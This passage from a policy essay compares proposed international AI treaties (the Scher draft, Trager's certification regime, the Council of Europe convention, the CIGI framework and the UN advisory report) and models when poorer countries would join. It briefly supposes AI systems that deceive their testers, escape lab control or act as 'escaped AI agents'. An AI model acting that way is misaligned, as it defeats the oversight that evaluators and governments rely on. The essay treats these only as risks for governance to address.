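The health ministry with the imported adviser could work within these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers a model learns) for each fragment of text. Adapting an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to a local language, using a billion fragments, would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a fiftieth of the level at which inspectors become involved. But the ministry's government would have no vote, because the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. Each could veto any decision. Other countries that joined might get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, though the draft doesn't specify how much, while countries that stayed out could not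 buy AI chips.

The draft also lets members attack a facility that is developing superintelligence if other methods fail. The council would review the attack. This should worry any small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty among some countries cannot override that rule for countries outside it.

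Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, ends the American lead and creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse in every way that matters. Anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely will find this trade-off absurd, although Scher and colleagues point out that a halt could also appeal to people worried about unemployment or concentrated power. They did not expect governments to sign soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route that starts with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident-notification deal that Trump and Xi discussed would fit near the start of this route.

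A less drastic design copies the rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries whose AI regulation meets minimum standards. National regulators would supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer industrial secrets. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and might also stop selling them chips. A country could lose its certificate for failing to enforce these bans. This is clever because governments would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a violator.

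Such a regime could cover algorithmic bias as well as threats to public safety, and the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of countries without experts of their own. Trager and colleagues also want it, or a sister body, to share safe AI. But a customs officer can't easily tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a shirt. The money-laundering precedent is also discouraging for poorer countries, which can find a certificate hardest to get and be harmed most by losing it. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold found that when the Financial Action Task Force put a country on its "grey list" for weak controls, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

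Other proposals differ mainly in what they ask of the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on developing and deploying frontier AI. The first claim depends partly on the second. Credible inspection can be enough if each government would rather hold back together than race but fears being the only one to hold back. It would not be enough if either would rather win the race, because the other side would only learn from inspection that it was losing.

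Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees a further obstacle because a pause would freeze the existing order, and China will not agree to come second permanently. He proposes that the United States be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat may lead China to negotiate, or to build more of its own chips.

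### A treaty about rights

Governments have already negotiated one binding AI treaty, a convention meant to keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy. They did so through the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The negotiations began in 2022, lasted about two years and included companies, campaigners and governments from outside Europe, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The convention opened for signature in September 2024.

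Members must protect human rights throughout an AI system's life, tell people when they are dealing with a machine where appropriate, and give them an effective way to complain. Governments must apply these rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them, so the convention would cover a health ministry's AI adviser even if a foreign company ran it. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the EU chose the rules and Ukraine chose other measures.

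The convention's exemptions cover much of what safety researchers fear. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available to outside users, unless tests might interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore lose control of a model in its own laboratory before the convention applied. The convention also provides no money or technology for poorer countries.

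Even with these exemptions, ratification has been slow. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania joined in June 2026. They include the United States, Britain, Japan and Uruguay, but not China, India or any African country. By late October only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member. A country that took no part in the negotiations cannot be invited to join until the convention takes effect, so the ministry's government probably could not join today even if it wanted to.

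### Adding benefits

The most ambitious combined design is the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Its goals are to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. Governments would first agree on these goals and some principles, then negotiate separate protocols. Topics for the nine possible protocols include access to AI, sharing the income from it, concentrated power, military use and public safety. None covers AI's own energy or water use, and green technology appears only as something AI might help to invent.

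The safety protocol, which they want first, sorts AI systems by risk:

- Systems with negligible global risk need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
- Only an international laboratory may build systems with a higher but tolerable risk.
- Nobody may build systems with an unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards exist.

Governments would decide how much risk to tolerate, and scientists would estimate the risk of each system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to be below one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that chance from pumps, valves and past failures, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that might deceive its testers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend using the most cautious reasonable estimate, which could put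 many useful systems in the forbidden group.

On fairness, they make a good argument that governments and companies will more readily promise to share a fortune before they have it. Under the Windfall Clause, for example, an AI company commits in advance to donate its profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far above any company's profit so far, so the clause would cost little now but would also give the health ministry nothing now.

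*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, takes nearly the opposite approach, proposing plenty of help for poorer countries and no limits on frontier systems. The report covers seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN and finds that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for training and computing power, and a global fund. It also considers an international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement but concludes that it was too early for one. Governments later created the panel and the dialogue, which required the least of them.

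*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025) explains that sharing "benefits" can mean different things. Giving a country computing power and data helps it build its own AI but can add to security risks. Paying for access to finished systems works faster but leaves the recipient dependent on the developer. Sharing income avoids both problems, but governments then have to decide who pays and who receives. The health ministry might prefer the first option and the company's home government the second, so a treaty that promised benefits without specifying which kind would leave that disagreement unresolved.

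### A patchwork of agreements

Governments might never choose a single design. The result could be a regime complex, a set of separate, partly overlapping agreements on one subject with nobody in overall charge. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that governments with different interests, facing uncertain science, would find it hard to build one comprehensive system for the climate. A loose set of agreements could adapt more easily, because governments can change one part without reopening the others. Keohane and Victor also warned that a badly arranged complex can produce confusion and conflicting rules.

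AI already has the beginnings of a regime complex in the Council of Europe's convention, the UN bodies, American export controls and the talks between Washington and Beijing. Some researchers want to extend it deliberately. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four connected institutions: national regulation, an international inspection agency, an agreement on advanced chips and a joint project among American allies. Even Scher and colleagues expect that in practice the functions of their draft would be split among several agreements.

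The table compares the designs. "Help" means what a country without a frontier company would receive.

| Design | Main duties | Members | Checks | Help | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No superintelligence; limits on training, chips and research | Led by the US and China, open to others | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence services | Possible access to infrastructure | A vote for most members; environment |
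| Trager and colleagues | National rules that meet shared standards | Could start small | Audits of countries | Cheap monitoring, shared safe AI | Military AI; environment |
| Council of Europe | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, one ratification | Reports to other members | None specified | Defence, national security, most research |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | General aims, then protocols | Eventually every country | An agency, under the safety protocol | Protocols not yet written | AI's energy and water use |
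| UN advisory body | None binding | Every UN member | None | A fund and a training network | Limits on frontier AI |
| Regime complex | Vary | Vary | Vary | Varies | Whatever nobody negotiates |

### When would a country join?

A simple calculation shows what happens when negotiators add access and sustainability to a safety treaty. Suppose that a country without AI companies gains 2, in arbitrary units, if the leading countries restrain themselves, because an engineered pandemic becomes less likely. It gets this benefit whether or not it joins, but it would lose 3 by joining, through inspectors, new laws and lost business.

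| What the treaty contains | Inside | Outside | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 | Stays out |
| Safety duties, and access worth 4 for members only | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 | 2 | Joins |
| The same, and a sustainability duty that costs 2 | 2 − 3 + 4 − 2 = 1 | 2 | Leaves |

In the last row, the country is better off than it would be with no treaty, but it leaves because it would be even better off outside. The 2 it gains from other countries' restraint appears in both columns, so it doesn't affect the decision. Unless its absence would cause the others to give up, a country joins only if the benefit of access exceeds the combined burden of the duties. Even a government that greatly fears an AI catastrophe might therefore stay out.

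Negotiators could bring the country back by making the sustainability duty lighter. If the duty only required data centres to report their electricity use, and this lowered the country's payoff by 0.5, the country would have 2.5 inside the treaty and would join. Negotiators could also punish outsiders, as Trager and colleagues propose. If losing trade lowered the country's payoff by 2, it would have nothing outside and would accept the 1 inside. But it had 2 outside before the trade penalty, so the treaty would have gained a member by making it poorer. A government in the Global South would be right to call this coercion, even if the treaty were good for the world as a whole.

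The access also has to be hard to get elsewhere. If open-weight models already provided half of it to everyone, the country would still have 3 inside the agreement but would now have 4 outside it, so it would not join. An offer of access from Washington or Beijing with no safety duties attached has the same effect.

The provider offers access only if the country's participation is worth more to it than the access costs. Suppose hosted access costs the provider 1 unit. If the country has large data centres where a company could hide a training run, its participation may be worth 3 units, so the provider offers access. If the country has clinics but no data centres, its participation may be worth only 0.5, so the provider offers nothing. Pure bargaining therefore tends to reward countries that already have some AI infrastructure.

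Poorer countries can improve their position by negotiating together, since even one gap may make a treaty much less valuable. They can also ask for help that costs the giver little. A developer that has already built a model can host it for a health ministry at a cost well below its value to patients. Cash, by contrast, costs the giver as much as it brings the recipient, and providers can't use the chips they send abroad. However, hosted access, the cheapest kind of help to provide, also creates the most dependence.

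### The case for one agreement

One argument for a single treaty is legitimacy. If frontier AI can harm everybody, two governments shouldn't settle the rules alone, and a treaty that also covers access gives other governments a reason to take part. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends one framework with annexes that governments negotiate separately, partly because scattered initiatives may produce incompatible rules and leave AI's benefits unequally distributed.

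A single treaty also gives negotiators more to trade, as the country in the example shows, and it could leave fewer gaps. With separate agreements, a company might train a model in a country that belongs to one and sell it from a country that belongs to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) accepts that a well-designed central body could discourage governments from shopping around for the easiest forum, but warns that getting stuck with a bad one may be worse than having several bodies.

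The Law of the Sea is a useful test of a single broad agreement, because governments negotiated it as a package in which nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. The talks lasted from 1973 to 1982 and covered navigation, fishing, pollution and mining. Developing countries won a fairness clause that required mining companies to share their technology. Most industrial countries then stayed out, and the convention took effect only in 1994, more than twenty years after the talks began, once governments had agreed to drop that requirement. Most of the world now accepts the treaty, though the United States still hasn't joined. Even the nine years of negotiation would be far too slow for frontier AI.

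A single treaty is also more likely to fail. Suppose negotiators have an even chance of agreeing on each of three subjects, independently. If the treaty requires agreement on all three, they succeed one time in eight. If they negotiate separately, they reach at least one agreement seven times in eight. Linking the subjects can improve the odds by giving each side something it wants, but it can also let whoever objects to the least popular part block the rest. The American government, which regards concern with climate and equity as an obsession, could then block an agreement on frontier safety. Negotiators can most easily avoid a veto by making the wording vaguer, as governments did in New Delhi.

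For this reason some researchers want to keep safety talks separate from bargaining. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts meet regularly without trading concessions. Talks on export controls would proceed separately. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports a similarly modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Experts can share a test for dangerous behaviour because both countries need it, and bargaining over it might delay it. This argument is convincing for sharing information, but it works less well for limits on what companies may build, because a government that accepts those gives up something valuable.

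A framework convention looks like a compromise between one treaty and several, but it does not link its protocols if each country can choose which ones to join. The United States could join the protocol on safety and ignore the one on access, while another country did the reverse. Villalobos and Maas (2024) observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that few people writing about AI governance had considered this kind of treaty.

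Human-rights law shows how separate treaties can leave governments with different commitments. Stix and Maas cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a success of incompletely theorized agreement. When governments turned it into binding law in 1966, they wrote one treaty on civil and political rights and another on economic and social rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second. Splitting the subject let each country join one treaty without accepting the rights it liked least.

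A framework would need a rule that no country can join one protocol without the other in order to link safety with access. That rule would give it most of the advantages of a single treaty and most of the risk. A framework that lacked the rule would be close to a regime complex with a shared conference and secretariat, which would still help members agree on definitions and notice when one subject had fallen behind.

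### If safety comes first

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with the safety protocol because the harm could be enormous and might come soon, and every country has an interest in preventing it. They add that this order does not mean safety takes precedence, and that governments can negotiate on several subjects at once. A diplomat from the Global South might reply that rich countries have given similar assurances before, yet the nuclear powers still have their weapons and climate finance arrived late.

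The fear is reasonable, because once the leading countries have the restraint they want, they have less reason to pay for anything else. A narrow deal could also worsen inequality by confining the best models to a few approved companies. According to Xinhua, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His company would benefit from wider release, but the people he described as left out would recognise the problem.

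Whether a safety agreement should wait depends on what it requires of countries without frontier companies. If the United States and China agree to warn each other about escaped AI agents, no other country gives anything up. Poorer countries would gain a little safety and lose no bargaining power, so delaying the deal to secure a computing fund would be a mistake. The same goes for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which most governments have already renounced. But if an agreement required other countries to admit inspectors, refuse uncertified goods or give up open-weight models, they should receive something in return at the same time.

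Governments could guarantee this in several ways, and the most important is probably the timing of each side's duties. As in the Pandemic Agreement, poorer countries' safety duties could begin only when the access scheme starts. The leading countries' limits on dangerous systems should begin at once, because delaying them would put everyone at risk.

The access scheme would also need its own income. A treaty could charge a fee for every frontier licence and pay it into a fund, with developed and developing countries each holding half the votes, as they do in the ozone fund. Governments that rely on the scheme would then not need new donor pledges every few years. The fee should be due from the first licence, unlike payments under the Windfall Clause, which begin only once a company makes enormous profits.

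Finally, poorer countries would need a way to respond if the help stopped. They could accept their duties for five years at a time and renew them only if the promised computing power and models had arrived. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons gave up similar leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The renewal should cover only duties that poorer countries can safely suspend, such as bans on trade with countries outside the agreement. If a missed delivery ended the ban on the most dangerous AI systems, they would face the danger along with everyone else.

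A guarantee of this kind works only if the other countries can withhold something the leading countries value. The draft by Scher and colleagues needs American and Chinese consent, control over a few chip manufacturers, and enough cooperation elsewhere to find hidden chips. Most low-income countries have little to withhold. A government that hosts large data centres has more, and could insist on access for its neighbours as well as itself before it admits inspectors. But it would need a reason to include its neighbours, because it could probably get a better deal alone.
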